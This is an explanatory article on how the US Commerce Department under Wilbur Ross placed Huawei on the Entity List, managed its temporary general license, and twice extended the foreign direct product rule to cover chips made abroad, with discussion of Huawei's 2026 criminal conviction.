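# Wilbur Ross, the Huawei Entity Listing and the Foreign Direct Product Rule

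## Putting Huawei on the Entity List: the power and the reasons

Between May 2019 and December 2020, the US Department of Commerce, under Secretary Wilbur Ross, used export controls to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American technology, especially advanced computer chips. Export controls are rules about which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. The department first blacklisted Huawei, then claimed authority over chips made in Taiwan when Huawei kept buying them from factories there. It later blacklisted SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

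Ross, who had made his fortune restructuring failing steel, coal and textile companies, was Donald Trump's commerce secretary from February 2017 to January 2021. One of his department's agencies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), did the technical work. BIS writes and enforces most US export controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers commercial products and "dual-use" ones, which have both civilian and military uses.

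Huawei, based in Shenzhen, sells phones and mobile network equipment. Federal prosecutors described it in their *Superseding Indictment* (2019) as the largest telecommunications equipment manufacturer in the world. It designed many of its own chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, which relied on outside foundries (companies that manufacture chips designed by others) to make them. The most important was Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry in the world. TSMC is a Taiwanese company, and its main factories are in Taiwan.

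### How a listing works

Suppliers need a license to send items under US export jurisdiction to foreign parties on the Entity List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. BIS can list a company without a conviction. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the BIS rule that listed Huawei, gives the standard as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

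The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, decides which companies to list. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote, but it must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry. A single department can therefore keep a company on the list when the others want to remove it, unless the president pressures that department to agree. The law also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments, so Huawei's American suppliers had no formal chance to object beforehand.

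BIS sets a review policy for each entry on the list. For Huawei it chose a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse a license application unless the applicant makes a strong case. It also withdrew the license exceptions that exporters can otherwise use. The requirement binds foreigners as well as Americans. For example, a distributor in Singapore needs a US license to sell American-made chips to Huawei, even if the chips left the United States long ago.

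The department announced the listing on May 15, 2019. According to International Trade Insights' *Huawei Targeted by Entity List Designation and Executive Order* (2019), BIS first told exporters that the listing would take effect on publication, scheduled for May 21, but then posted a copy with an effective date of May 16. Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019) gives the effective time as 4:15 p.m. Eastern. Any supplier who had planned to use the extra days to ship could no longer do so, because BIS let through only goods already on their way to a port.

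Besides Huawei, the rule covered 68 affiliates outside the United States, in 26 destinations. Thirty-five of them, including HiSilicon, were in mainland China. BIS argued that Huawei would otherwise use these companies to get around its own listing. On August 19, 2019, BIS added 46 more, bringing the total to 114 affiliates.

### Why a chip from Taiwan could still reach Huawei

All of this applies only to items "subject to the EAR", the regulations' term for items within US export jurisdiction. These include anything in the United States and anything of American origin, wherever it is. A product made abroad is subject to the EAR if it contains enough controlled American content or falls under the foreign direct product rule, which is based on the American technology used to make an item. In 2019 that rule was too narrow to cover most of Huawei's chips.

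The de minimis rule determines whether a foreign-made product contains enough American content to be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The exporter adds up the value of the American parts, software and technology in the product, counting only content that would itself need a license for the destination country, and divides the total by the value of the finished product. The threshold was 25 percent for China and 10 percent for a few countries under heavier restrictions, such as Iran. At or below the threshold, the product is outside the EAR, and the Entity List does not apply to it.

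Suppose, using invented figures, that TSMC made a phone processor to HiSilicon's design and sold it for $40. If the processor contained $3 worth of controlled American content, that content made up 7.5 percent of the price, and TSMC could have shipped the chip to Huawei without a U.S. license. It would have needed one only if the controlled content had exceeded $10, or 25 percent of the price.

The sum oddly leaves out the American tools without which the chip could hardly have existed. TSMC's factories depended on American machines, and HiSilicon's engineers designed their circuits with American software. But the machines stay in the factory and the software stays on the engineers' computers, so neither is "incorporated" in the chip and both count as zero. BIS had cut Huawei off from finished American components but not from TSMC, which had the best chip factory in the world and said within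 days of the listing that its shipments to Huawei would continue.

### The case for the listing

BIS's published argument for the listing has four steps:

1. There is reasonable cause to believe that Huawei broke US sanctions on Iran and deceived the officials who enforce them.
2. Conduct of that kind is contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.
3. Huawei's foreign affiliates pose a significant risk of acting on its behalf in such activities.
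4. So BIS should review shipments to all of them in advance, with a presumption against approval.

The first step rested on a 13-count indictment, unsealed in January 2019. Prosecutors alleged, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Charged*, that Huawei had secretly controlled Skycom, a company in Iran, and lied about it to banks, Congress and the FBI. One bank, relying on Huawei's assurances, cleared more than $100 million of Skycom-related transactions through the United States between 2010 and 2014. Prosecutors also said that when Huawei learned of the investigation in 2017, it destroyed evidence and tried to move witnesses to China.

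These accusations were unproven. Huawei had pleaded not guilty that March, as Courthouse News' *Huawei Denies Iran Sanction Charges Leveled in US* (2019) reported, and a trial was years away. Still, a grand jury needs probable cause to indict, and it is hard to argue that an indictment this detailed falls short of "reasonable cause". The second step is even easier, because sanctions on Iran are an instrument of US foreign policy and breaking them is contrary to that policy almost by definition.

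Ross gave a different reason when he announced the listing. He said it would stop foreign-owned companies from using American technology in ways that could undermine US national security or foreign policy. His concern was what Huawei might do with the things it bought, while the indictment was mostly about what Huawei had told its bankers.

The two connect at one point, because a company that hid an Iranian affiliate for years is a risky customer, and American goods sold to it might end up in Iran too. The risk of diversion justifies checking where goods go, but it is a much weaker reason for a presumption against selling Huawei a part for a phone that a customer in Shenzhen will buy. Justifying that presumption also requires the premise that Huawei's own growth as a maker of networks and chips is a danger to the United States. Many American officials believed this, but BIS did not argue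 it in the rule.

The committee may have had more evidence than BIS published, since BIS introduced the indictment with the words "To illustrate", which implies that there were other grounds. Any such evidence may have been classified. Nobody outside the government could examine it, so the public case has to be judged on what BIS published.

Ross had sounded closer to the printed version in January, when he announced the charges alongside the Justice Department and complained that Chinese firms "have broken our export laws and undermined sanctions". A company can fix lawbreaking by admitting guilt, paying a fine and accepting supervision, but no settlement will help if the problem is that Huawei has advanced technology. The Commerce Department never said clearly which problem it meant, and this caused much of the later confusion.

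### What the jury decided in 2026

The criminal case took seven and a half more years. On November 24, 2026, after an 11-week trial and four days of deliberation, a federal jury in Brooklyn found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts, according to Davis (2026), *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets*. BIS cannot have relied on the racketeering and trade-secret charges when it listed Huawei in May 2019, because prosecutors added them only in February 2020, in the indictment announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Conglomerate Huawei and Subsidiaries Charged in Racketeering Conspiracy*. The table sorts the charges using the list of convictions in The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud*. IEEPA is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the Iran sanctions.

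| Charge | In the indictment BIS cited in 2019? | Singled out in the listing rule? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating IEEPA | Yes | Yes | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to violate IEEPA | Yes | Yes | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Yes | Yes, as a plot to obstruct the Treasury's sanctions office | Guilty |
| Bank fraud, wire fraud and conspiracy to commit them | Yes | No | Guilty |
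| Money laundering conspiracy | Yes | No | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to obstruct justice | Yes | Only in a general reference to "deceptive and obstructive acts" | Not guilty |
| Conspiracy to steal trade secrets | No | No | Guilty |
| Racketeering conspiracy | No | No | Not guilty |

The first three rows contain the central allegations of the 2019 case, and the jury convicted on all of them. It found them proven beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the reasonable cause BIS had needed to add Huawei to the Entity List.

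The acquittal on obstruction partly weakens BIS's explanation for listing the affiliates, which had cited obstructive acts. The jury did not find that Huawei had conspired to obstruct the investigation. The fraud convictions still support the other part of the explanation, that Huawei engaged in deception. The acquittal on racketeering was the bigger defeat for prosecutors, who had used the charge to portray the whole company as a criminal enterprise, but it has no bearing on the reasons BIS gave in 2019.

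The verdict also does little to support Ross's broader claim. The closest support is an allegation that Huawei, through Skycom, helped the Iranian authorities monitor internet users and watch protesters. The allegation is serious, but BIS did not mention it in the 2019 rule, and it does not show Huawei using American technology against the United States.

Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, told reporters "We fully expect to appeal" (Ganglani, 2026, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*), and the company called the remaining charges as baseless as the racketeering one. At trial, the defense argued that prosecutors had turned isolated wrongdoing by a few of more than 200,000 employees into a grand conspiracy (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). An appeal in a federal criminal case normally follows sentencing, which the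 court has set for September 14, 2027. The penalties could run to billions of dollars. The conviction, appeal and sentence do not change the listing, which only the committee can lift.

### The alternatives, and what happened to ZTE

In 2019 the Commerce Department could have waited for the court, but the best argument against this is that it would have waited until the end of 2026. Another alternative was to protect American networks directly. On the day the listing was announced, Trump signed an executive order that let the department block purchases of telecommunications equipment from companies under a foreign adversary's control. The order addressed the fear of spying or sabotage through Huawei's equipment in the United States. The listing restricts what Huawei buys, not what Americans buy from Huawei, so that fear cannot be the main reason for it.

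BIS could also have listed Huawei on milder terms, with case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. This would have suited the concern about diversion better and cost American suppliers less. But such review works only if officials can find out where the goods end up, and prosecutors had accused Huawei of concealing that kind of information from its own banks.

BIS had already put ZTE, Huawei's smaller Chinese rival, on the Entity List in 2016. ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally shipping American-origin items to Iran, obstructing justice and making a false statement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions*. The remedy fit the offense much more closely than in Huawei's case, because ZTE had admitted to re-exporting goods that export controls cover.

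In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and imposed a denial order. A denial order is harsher than a listing because it penalizes a violation and bars a company outright from receiving items subject to the EAR, while a listing leaves room for licenses. Within weeks ZTE had stopped its main operations. People called the order a "death penalty", according to the law-firm note *Department of Commerce Announces New Sanctions on Huawei* (2019). Trump then announced on Twitter that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get ZTE back into business, and told the Commerce Department to make it happen. In June Ross announced a settlement. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted a compliance team answerable to the department. BIS lifted the ban in July.

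The ZTE case showed that American components gave Washington enormous power over a Chinese telecommunications company. It also showed that the president would give up that power for a good enough deal, which Beijing had good reason to remember. Huawei was a harder target than ZTE, however, because HiSilicon designed its chips and TSMC made them.

In its first response, *Media Statement Regarding the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2019), Huawei said the decision was "in no one's interest", would do significant economic harm to its American suppliers and would affect tens of thousands of American jobs. Huawei, which had the most to lose, gave no breakdown of the jobs figure. Its American suppliers did have substantial business at stake, since about $11 billion of the roughly $70 billion Huawei spent on components in 2018 went to American companies such as Qualcomm, Intel and Micron. Within days,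 the Commerce Department conceded part of the point by issuing a 90-day temporary general license, which Ross said in *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) would give operators "time to make other arrangements". But Huawei's statement did not address the Iran allegations, and a government that considers a company dangerous may accept economic harm in order to restrict it.

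### Was Huawei a bargaining chip?

Critics suspected from the start that the listing was a move in Trump's trade war, and the timing added to their suspicion. Talks with China had just stalled, and on May 10, 2019, the United States raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10 to 25 percent. The Huawei announcement came five days later.

Ross tried to keep the action against Huawei separate from the trade negotiations with China. In January 2019 he called the criminal charges against the company "wholly separate" from the talks, and in May he presented the listing as a matter of national security. Trump repeatedly linked them. In December 2018, after Canadian police arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request, Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in her case if it helped secure a trade deal. On May 23, 2019, a week after the listing took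 effect, he told reporters that Huawei was "very dangerous" and, in the same remarks, that he could imagine including it in a trade deal.

Those two views are hard to reconcile, because Chinese purchases of soybeans would not reduce any danger posed by Huawei's access to American technology. The remark also damaged Ross's case abroad, because the United States was then asking its allies to keep Huawei out of their networks on security grounds.

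Even so, the events do not fit the strong version of the charge, that the listing was only ever a bargaining chip. The criminal investigation was under way by 2017, before the tariffs began, and Huawei stayed on the list when the United States and China signed their "phase one" trade agreement in January 2020. More likely, the officials who prepared the listing wanted it for its own sake, while the president saw it as something he could trade away, as he had done with ZTE.

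## Deciding which sales to Huawei could continue

After May 16, 2019, a supplier had two lawful ways to send Huawei an item subject to the EAR. It could use the temporary general license, a standing permission that BIS created four days after the listing took effect to keep existing Huawei equipment running. For anything new, such as memory chips for next year's phones, the supplier had to apply for an individual license and try to overcome the presumption of denial.

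### What the temporary general license allowed

For a few kinds of transaction, the general license restored the rules of May 15, 2019, so a shipment that had needed no license on that day still needed none. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) covered four activities:

- maintaining networks and equipment already in operation, under contracts signed on or before May 16, 2019
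- servicing Huawei handsets already on public sale by that date, including software updates
- telling Huawei about security flaws in its products, as part of research needed to keep existing networks and handsets secure
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in recognized international bodies

American phone companies could still buy from Huawei, but they needed relief from the export rule because some of Huawei's equipment depended on American suppliers for its upkeep. For example, an American firm might have written part of the software in a Huawei base station in Montana. Without the general license, the firm would have needed an individual license to send Huawei a corrected version, and the carrier might have had to do without the fix.

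BIS revised the terms in August 2019, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2019). Patches could no longer add functions to the software. The network permission now explicitly excluded general-purpose computers and equipment for making semiconductors. BIS dropped the standards permission but widened the one for handsets to include tablets, smart watches and home routers.

BIS also began requiring exporters to get a signed certificate from Huawei that a shipment qualified, where previously they had certified this themselves. BIS was relying on the word of a company it had listed partly for deceiving American officials. Still, Huawei was the party that knew where a part would end up, and the certificate at least created a record that investigators could check.

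### Five extensions

BIS extended the license five times, for about 45 or 90 days at a time.

| Step | Date | New expiry date | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original license | May 20, 2019 | August 19, 2019 | Four activities permitted |
| First extension | August 19, 2019 | November 18, 2019 | Standards work dropped; Huawei must certify |
| Second extension | November 18, 2019 | February 16, 2020 | Nothing but the date |
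| Third extension | February 13, 2020 | April 1, 2020 | Nothing but the date |
| Fourth extension | March 10, 2020 | May 15, 2020 | BIS asks for public comments |
| Fifth extension | May 15, 2020 | August 13, 2020 | BIS warns that the license may end |
| Expiry | August 13, 2020 | None | BIS deletes the license from the EAR on August 17 |

The rules gave little explanation for the extensions. For the one in February, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2020) says only that the government "has decided to extend" the license. Ross explained the reasons publicly. In August 2019 he told Fox Business Network that customers in rural America needed "a little more time to wean themselves off", according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. grants Huawei another 90 days to buy from American suppliers*. In November he said in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement that without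 an extension, people in some of the most remote parts of the country would be "left in the dark".

The Rural Wireless Association, a trade group with an interest in the outcome, told BIS that "as much as a quarter" of rural carriers had Huawei equipment in operation. That is an upper figure, and it counts carriers, many of them tiny, rather than customers. A network would not usually fail on the day its supplier lost the right to patch it, but it would become harder to repair and easier to attack. This is a good reason for a transition, though a less dramatic one than Ross's phrase implied.

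Ross's argument also covered only part of what BIS had allowed. The license applied to Huawei networks and phones in most of the world, so an American supplier could use it to help maintain a network in Germany. Ross had mentioned foreign operators when he announced the license in May, but by November he was talking about rural America, which was easier to defend to an American audience.

### The 2020 consultation

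In its March 2020 *Request for Comments on Future Extensions of Temporary General License (TGL)*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally asked users of the license how long each organization would take to stop depending on it, what the change would cost, and whether some equipment had no substitute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) summarizes the 25 comments the bureau received. Thirteen came from companies and major trade associations, all of which wanted to keep the license. Many asked for it to be made permanent or extended by three to 18 months, and almost all raised the strain that COVID-19 was putting on networks and budgets. Carriers wanted to replace old Huawei equipment as it wore out. The other twelve comments came from individuals or anonymous writers, who strongly criticized Huawei, the Chinese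 government, the license or the department for allowing it, and wanted the license ended immediately.

The near-even split is weak evidence of public opinion, since anyone could comment. The companies' comments were more useful because they described costs and timetables. BIS agreed with the companies that repeated short extensions created "unneeded burdens on industry and the U.S. Government", but it still ended the license, saying the license had always been temporary.

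In November 2019 the Federal Communications Commission barred the carriers from spending its subsidies on Huawei equipment, and early in 2020 Congress authorized $1 billion to help replace it. But Congress did not provide replacement money until December 2020, four months after the license expired.

### What BIS kept

BIS made one of the license's permissions, for cybersecurity research, permanent. It did this through footnote 2 on Huawei's Entity List entries, which lifts the license requirement for telling Huawei about security flaws when that helps protect networks already in service. A researcher who finds a flaw in a Huawei router can therefore report it to Huawei without applying for a license.

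The commenters who persuaded BIS had also asked to keep supplying patches for phones that millions of people already owned, but BIS let that permission expire. An American company could still tell Huawei about a flaw, but it might need a license to send Huawei the patch.

BIS dropped the permission for standards work in August 2019. Technical standards are the shared specifications that let one company's phone work on another's network, and engineers from rival companies write them together. BIS thought the existing rules were enough because published information is outside the EAR, but standards groups also exchange unpublished material. The law firm Wiley warned in *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* (2019) that the change could have "a chilling effect" on American participation. Huawei's engineers could still attend, so the change risked giving Huawei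 more influence over the next generation of networks.

BIS fixed this in June 2020. Companies no longer needed a license to release technology to members of a standards organization for developing a standard. The technology had to be either EAR99, the class for items not on the main control list, or controlled only for antiterrorism reasons, which are the least restricted categories.

Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has objected to loosening the Entity List for standards work. In the committee's *McCaul Warns Weakening Entity Listings Will Undermine U.S. Security*, he argued that a listed Chinese company could use a standards body to force transfers of American technology, and that even "low-level" technology can matter. He has a point about low-level technology, but keeping American engineers out of standards meetings would not remove Huawei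 from them.

### Individual licenses and the suppliers

Huawei's American suppliers cared more about new sales, which the general license did not cover. In June 2019 the chipmaker Broadcom cut its revenue forecast for the year by $2 billion, blaming both the trade conflict and the Huawei ban. Micron, which makes memory chips, said the ban had cost it nearly $200 million in one quarter. It resumed some shipments after concluding that certain products were not subject to the EAR.

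Google lobbied for an exemption so that it could keep supplying its Android software. It warned the administration that a sweeping ban could damage national security because Huawei would build its own, less secure version of Android, according to *U.S. grants Huawei new 90-day licence extension for the third time* (2019), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that drew on the Financial Times. Google also had a commercial interest in making this argument.

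The Trump administration kept changing what it told suppliers. After meeting Xi in June 2019, Trump said American companies could sell to Huawei again. Ross explained in July that his department would license sales that posed no threat to national security. But *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* quotes him as saying on August 19 that there were no "specific licenses being granted for anything", and suggests that approvals might well depend on the trade talks. By early November the department had received 260 requests, "frankly more than we would've thought", and Ross promised quite a few approvals soon. The department began granting some later that month.

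Ross's test for allowing a sale to Huawei was that it pose no threat to national security, which left much undecided. BIS had listed the whole company as a national security risk, so officials now had to decide which products could safely be sold to it. They had not published a list of those products, so a supplier could find out only by applying for a license.

### Approvals worth $61 billion

In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures on export licenses for sales to Huawei and to SMIC, which BIS had added to the Entity List in December 2020. The figures cover November 9, 2020, to April 20, 2021, the last months of the Trump administration and the first of Biden's. The numbers below come from Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*.

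| Outcome | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113, worth $61.4 billion | 188, worth $41.9 billion |
| Returned without action | 48, worth $29.8 billion | 17, worth $1.2 billion |
| Denied | 2, worth $57.4 million | 1, worth $57.4 million |

BIS approved 67 percent of the Huawei applications and 91 percent of those for SMIC. Six Huawei applications have no listed outcome. "Returned without action" means that BIS sent the application back without a decision, sometimes because it was incomplete. Foley Hoag suggests that some applicants may have asked for their applications back when they met opposition, so some of these returns were probably effectively refusals.

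Two things make an approval rate of 67 percent less surprising under a presumption of denial. Companies mostly apply when they expect to succeed. And in August 2020, when BIS brought many more foreign-made items under US control, it promised case-by-case review for items that could support only technology below the 5G level. BIS said its licensing followed a policy developed under Trump and continued under Biden, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*.

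The dollar values are more misleading than the approval rates. Huawei bought about $11 billion of components from American companies in the whole of 2018, so $61 billion in under six months can hardly be a record of what suppliers shipped. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) gives several reasons for the gap:

- A license generally lasts four years, and its value is the exporter's estimate of sales over the whole period.
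- Many exporters never use the full amount.
- Since August 2020 the totals have included foreign-made consumer goods that had never needed a US license before. BIS approved office furniture and exercise equipment for Huawei, as well as touchscreen sensors.
- Some of the goods never go to Huawei. If an American company sells test equipment to a foreign factory that makes parts for Huawei, the equipment needs a license and its value goes into the total.

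The totals for Huawei and SMIC may also overlap. The two denials for Huawei were worth $57,408,002 and the single denial for SMIC was worth $57,408,000, which suggests that one application named both companies. News reports added the two companies' approval totals to reach almost $103 billion, a figure that may count some approvals twice.

None of this shows that the approvals were harmless. BIS said that nearly half of the items in the least restricted categories were semiconductors. The public figures do not show which semiconductors these were or how many shipped.

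### From approvals to revocations

McCaul kept pressing BIS to deny more applications. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023), he complained that officials had denied only 8 percent of licenses for listed Chinese companies in the first three months of 2022. BIS's own summary gives a much higher figure, saying that officials denied, revoked or returned about 33 percent of such applications between 2018 and 2023, and 62 percent by value. The two figures cover different periods, and BIS's also includes returned applications, which far outnumbered outright denials in the 2021 data.

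Policy towards Huawei tightened. In January 2023 Reuters reported that the United States had stopped granting new licenses for exports to the company. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) wrote to ask whether this was true, shortly after BIS's head, Alan Estevez, had told a hearing that the policy was still "under assessment". Between January and early July 2024, BIS revoked eight licenses involving Huawei, including ones that allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell it laptop and phone chips.

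Huawei was still on the Entity List in 2026, but it is unclear how freely officials granted licenses for sales to it in 2025 and 2026. BIS's 2024 summary described a case-by-case policy dating from 2019 and 2020, and its totals end in December 2023. The law keeps individual applications confidential, so a change in practice can go unannounced. A delay can also have the same effect as a refusal. In August 2026 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, surveyed its members about exports to China generally. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (Khalid, 2026) reports that 82 percent of the firms with long delays said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order.

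### A sudden cutoff or a phased one?

Ending support for existing equipment at once would have hurt people who had already bought Huawei products, while doing little to Huawei. Its chairman, Liang Hua, said the November 2019 extension would not have "a substantial impact" on its business "either way". Huawei had reason to look unbothered, but his claim is believable because the license did not let it buy parts for new products. The argument for a sudden cutoff, that a dangerous company should get no help and that every extension lets its customers put off leaving, was therefore weak for existing equipment.

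BIS is more open to criticism for how it ran the transition. Carriers ended up with almost 15 months, but never more than about three at a time, and each extension gave them reason to expect another. A single deadline 15 months away, with funding for replacement equipment already in place, would have given them the same time and a clearer reason to use it. BIS might reply that it did not know in May 2019 how long carriers needed, but it waited ten months to ask.

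New sales were harder to decide, and the choice depended on whether Huawei could buy the same thing elsewhere. If it could, refusing a license moved the revenue to a foreign competitor and left Huawei no worse off. BIS makes this argument in its 2024 summary and adds that lost sales weaken American research. If Huawei had no other source, approving a license gave it what the listing was supposed to withhold. The strongest reason to refuse ordinary sales too is that even a harmless part could help Huawei sell more phones and pay for more chip design.

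Huawei's most important chips were outside this system, so TSMC could keep making and shipping them without filing an application, while American suppliers waited for answers to theirs.

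## Extending US control to chips made abroad

On May 15, 2020, a year after listing Huawei, BIS claimed authority over the chips TSMC was making for the company. It did this by rewriting the foreign direct product rule, which brings some foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction because they are made using American technology. The May version covered chips Huawei had designed. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips, so in August BIS rewrote the rule again to cover almost any chip Huawei might want.

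### Why the older rule missed Huawei's chips

Whether the older rule covered an item depended on the kind of US technology or software behind it, its classification in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its destination. The classification usually excluded Huawei's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), the notice that announced the May change, describes the older rule as applying to products controlled for national security reasons and to certain military and space items. Phone processors and most network chips are mass-market parts under much lighter controls, so TSMC could make them on American machines without making them subject to the EAR.

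The older rule also did not depend on who the buyer was, so adding Huawei to the Entity List did not widen it. Officials considered lowering the de minimis threshold for Huawei instead, but that would have had little effect on TSMC, because the American machines it uses do not count towards the threshold.

### The May 2020 test

BIS attached a "footnote 1" to all of Huawei's entries on the Entity List. From then on, a company supplying Huawei with something made outside the United States had to ask three questions:

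1. Did Huawei, or a listed affiliate such as HiSilicon, design it?
2. Did specified US technology or software produce it, either directly or through the factory's equipment?
3. Does the supplier know that it is going to Huawei or a listed affiliate?

If all three answers were yes, the supplier needed a license and faced a presumption of denial.

BIS named 16 categories of technology and software for electronics, computing and telecommunications, including the programs engineers use to lay out circuits. A design that HiSilicon made with such a program was subject to the EAR. A finished chip was covered if the factory used essential equipment, including testing machines, that was a "direct product" of the listed American technology. The equipment did not have to come from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan could fall under US law if the factory used a machine built in Japan from American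 technology.

Under the EAR, "knowledge" of a circumstance includes awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur, so a supplier could not escape the rule by deliberately not asking.

Ross explained the rule change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. He said that Huawei had stepped up its attempts to undermine the 2019 restrictions "through an indigenization effort" that still depended on American technology, and that the department had to amend rules "exploited by Huawei and HiSilicon".

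"Exploited" is a loaded word for buying chips that the department's own rules had left uncontrolled. Huawei accused the US government of bad faith, according to WilmerHale's *Commerce Department Escalates US-China Technology Competition, Targeting Huawei Again*. Still, Ross had a reasonable point, because it makes little sense to refuse Huawei an American chip if TSMC can use American machines to make Huawei an equally good one.

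"Indigenization" was an odd description of the problem, though, because Huawei had little reason to move production to China while TSMC would take its orders. The May rule gave it a very strong reason to do so.

### What the August version added

Huawei stood to lose its own processors under the May rule, but it had an obvious alternative that would let it keep making phones. MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, designs phone processors and has TSMC make them. Because Huawei had not designed these chips, the rule did not cover them, and MediaTek could sell them to Huawei without a license.

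BIS closed this gap on August 17, 2020, by dropping the question about design. A foreign-made item that passed the technology test now needed a license if the supplier knew that either of these was true:

- The item would go into, or help to make or develop, any part, component or equipment that Huawei produced, bought or ordered.
- Huawei was a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser, intermediate recipient or end user.

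A supplier could need a license even if it did not deal with Huawei directly. If a sensor maker sold to a camera-module company and knew that the modules were for Huawei phones, the sensor maker needed a license. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020), Ross said Huawei had "worked through third parties" to get American technology.

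The table shows how both versions apply to four cases. In each case, the item is made outside the United States and the supplier knows it is for Huawei.

| Item | May 15 version | August 17 version |
|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon processor made by TSMC | License needed | License needed |
| MediaTek's standard phone processor, made by TSMC | No license, because Huawei did not design it | License needed |
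| Standard memory chip or disk drive made with US-derived equipment | No license, because Huawei did not design it | License needed |
| Chip made without any listed US technology, software or equipment derived from them | No license | No license |

The last case was nearly hypothetical for advanced chips in 2020. As Covington noted in *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology Abroad* (2020), BIS read "essential" equipment to mean any listed equipment involved in any stage of production. A factory could buy nearly everything from Japanese and European suppliers and still fall under the rule because of one listed inspection machine.

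The August rule allowed case-by-case review of items below the 5G level, but only for foreign-made items controlled under footnote 1. On paper, a chip made in Taiwan could therefore get more lenient treatment than the same chip made in Texas. The policy suited Qualcomm, which has its phone chips made in Asia. In November 2020 Qualcomm got permission to sell Huawei some 4G products, and Huawei's 2021 flagship phones used 4G versions of Qualcomm processors.

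### The grace period

BIS let foundries finish chips that were already in production before May 15, 2020, and ship them without a license until September 14. For example, TSMC could ship HiSilicon processors by that deadline if it had started the wafer on May 11, but if it had started the wafer on May 18, it needed a license no matter when it shipped them.

An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, so four months was enough to finish chips already in production. The August version allowed much less time for the chips it newly covered. They also had to ship by September 14, and their production had to have started before August 17. A MediaTek processor begun on August 10 would probably have missed the deadline.

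### Which comments BIS accepted

The Bureau of Industry and Security received 11 comments on the May rule. It accepted those that identified ways for Huawei to keep buying chips made with American technology. That gap in the rule had also created "an uneven playing field", because sellers of comparable American chips needed licenses and foreign sellers did not.

One commenter told BIS that several companies often contribute to a chip's design, which made it hard to say whether Huawei had "developed" a chip. It asked BIS to exclude chips that Huawei had not wholly or primarily designed. BIS agreed that the design test was hard to apply, but it solved the problem by removing the test, which put all of those chips under control.

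BIS rejected three other requests:

- One commenter wanted the grace period extended to six months. BIS said no other producer had asked for this.
- A trade association wanted an exemption for older technology, such as radio chips made on 28-, 65- or 130-nanometer processes. BIS said it had considered a technical cutoff before May and decided that the government needed to review every transaction.
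- Another commenter wanted a promise of licenses for nonsensitive American chips that Huawei could easily get elsewhere. BIS kept the presumption of denial and said that foreign-made chips would now face the same policy.

The refusal to exempt older chips is the hardest decision to reconcile with the rest of the rule. BIS treated 4G equipment more leniently because it was less advanced, yet it would not exempt a radio chip made with a process that was many years old. Suppliers could seek approval for some of these chips through case-by-case review, but each had to apply and wait.

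Suppliers also asked how they could be expected to investigate their customers' whole supply chains. BIS referred them to its definition of "knowledge" and its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which were of little help to a company several steps away from the finished phone.

### How the chip industry responded

In May, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, worried about disruption but said the rule looked less damaging than broader approaches the administration had considered. In August it said it was "surprised and concerned" that the administration had abandoned the narrow approach. The May rule had mostly hurt foundries and Huawei, while the August rule also hit American companies' sales of standard chips made abroad.

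SEMI, the association for makers of chip equipment and materials, worried that factories would have a reason to avoid American machines if using them let Washington decide which customers the factories could serve. SEMI said the May rule had already cost nearly $17 million in sales to companies unrelated to Huawei. That is a tiny sum for this industry, and American equipment makers grew quickly over the next two years as factories everywhere expanded. But a foundry can take many years to replace its tools, so strong sales in 2021 do not disprove SEMI's argument.

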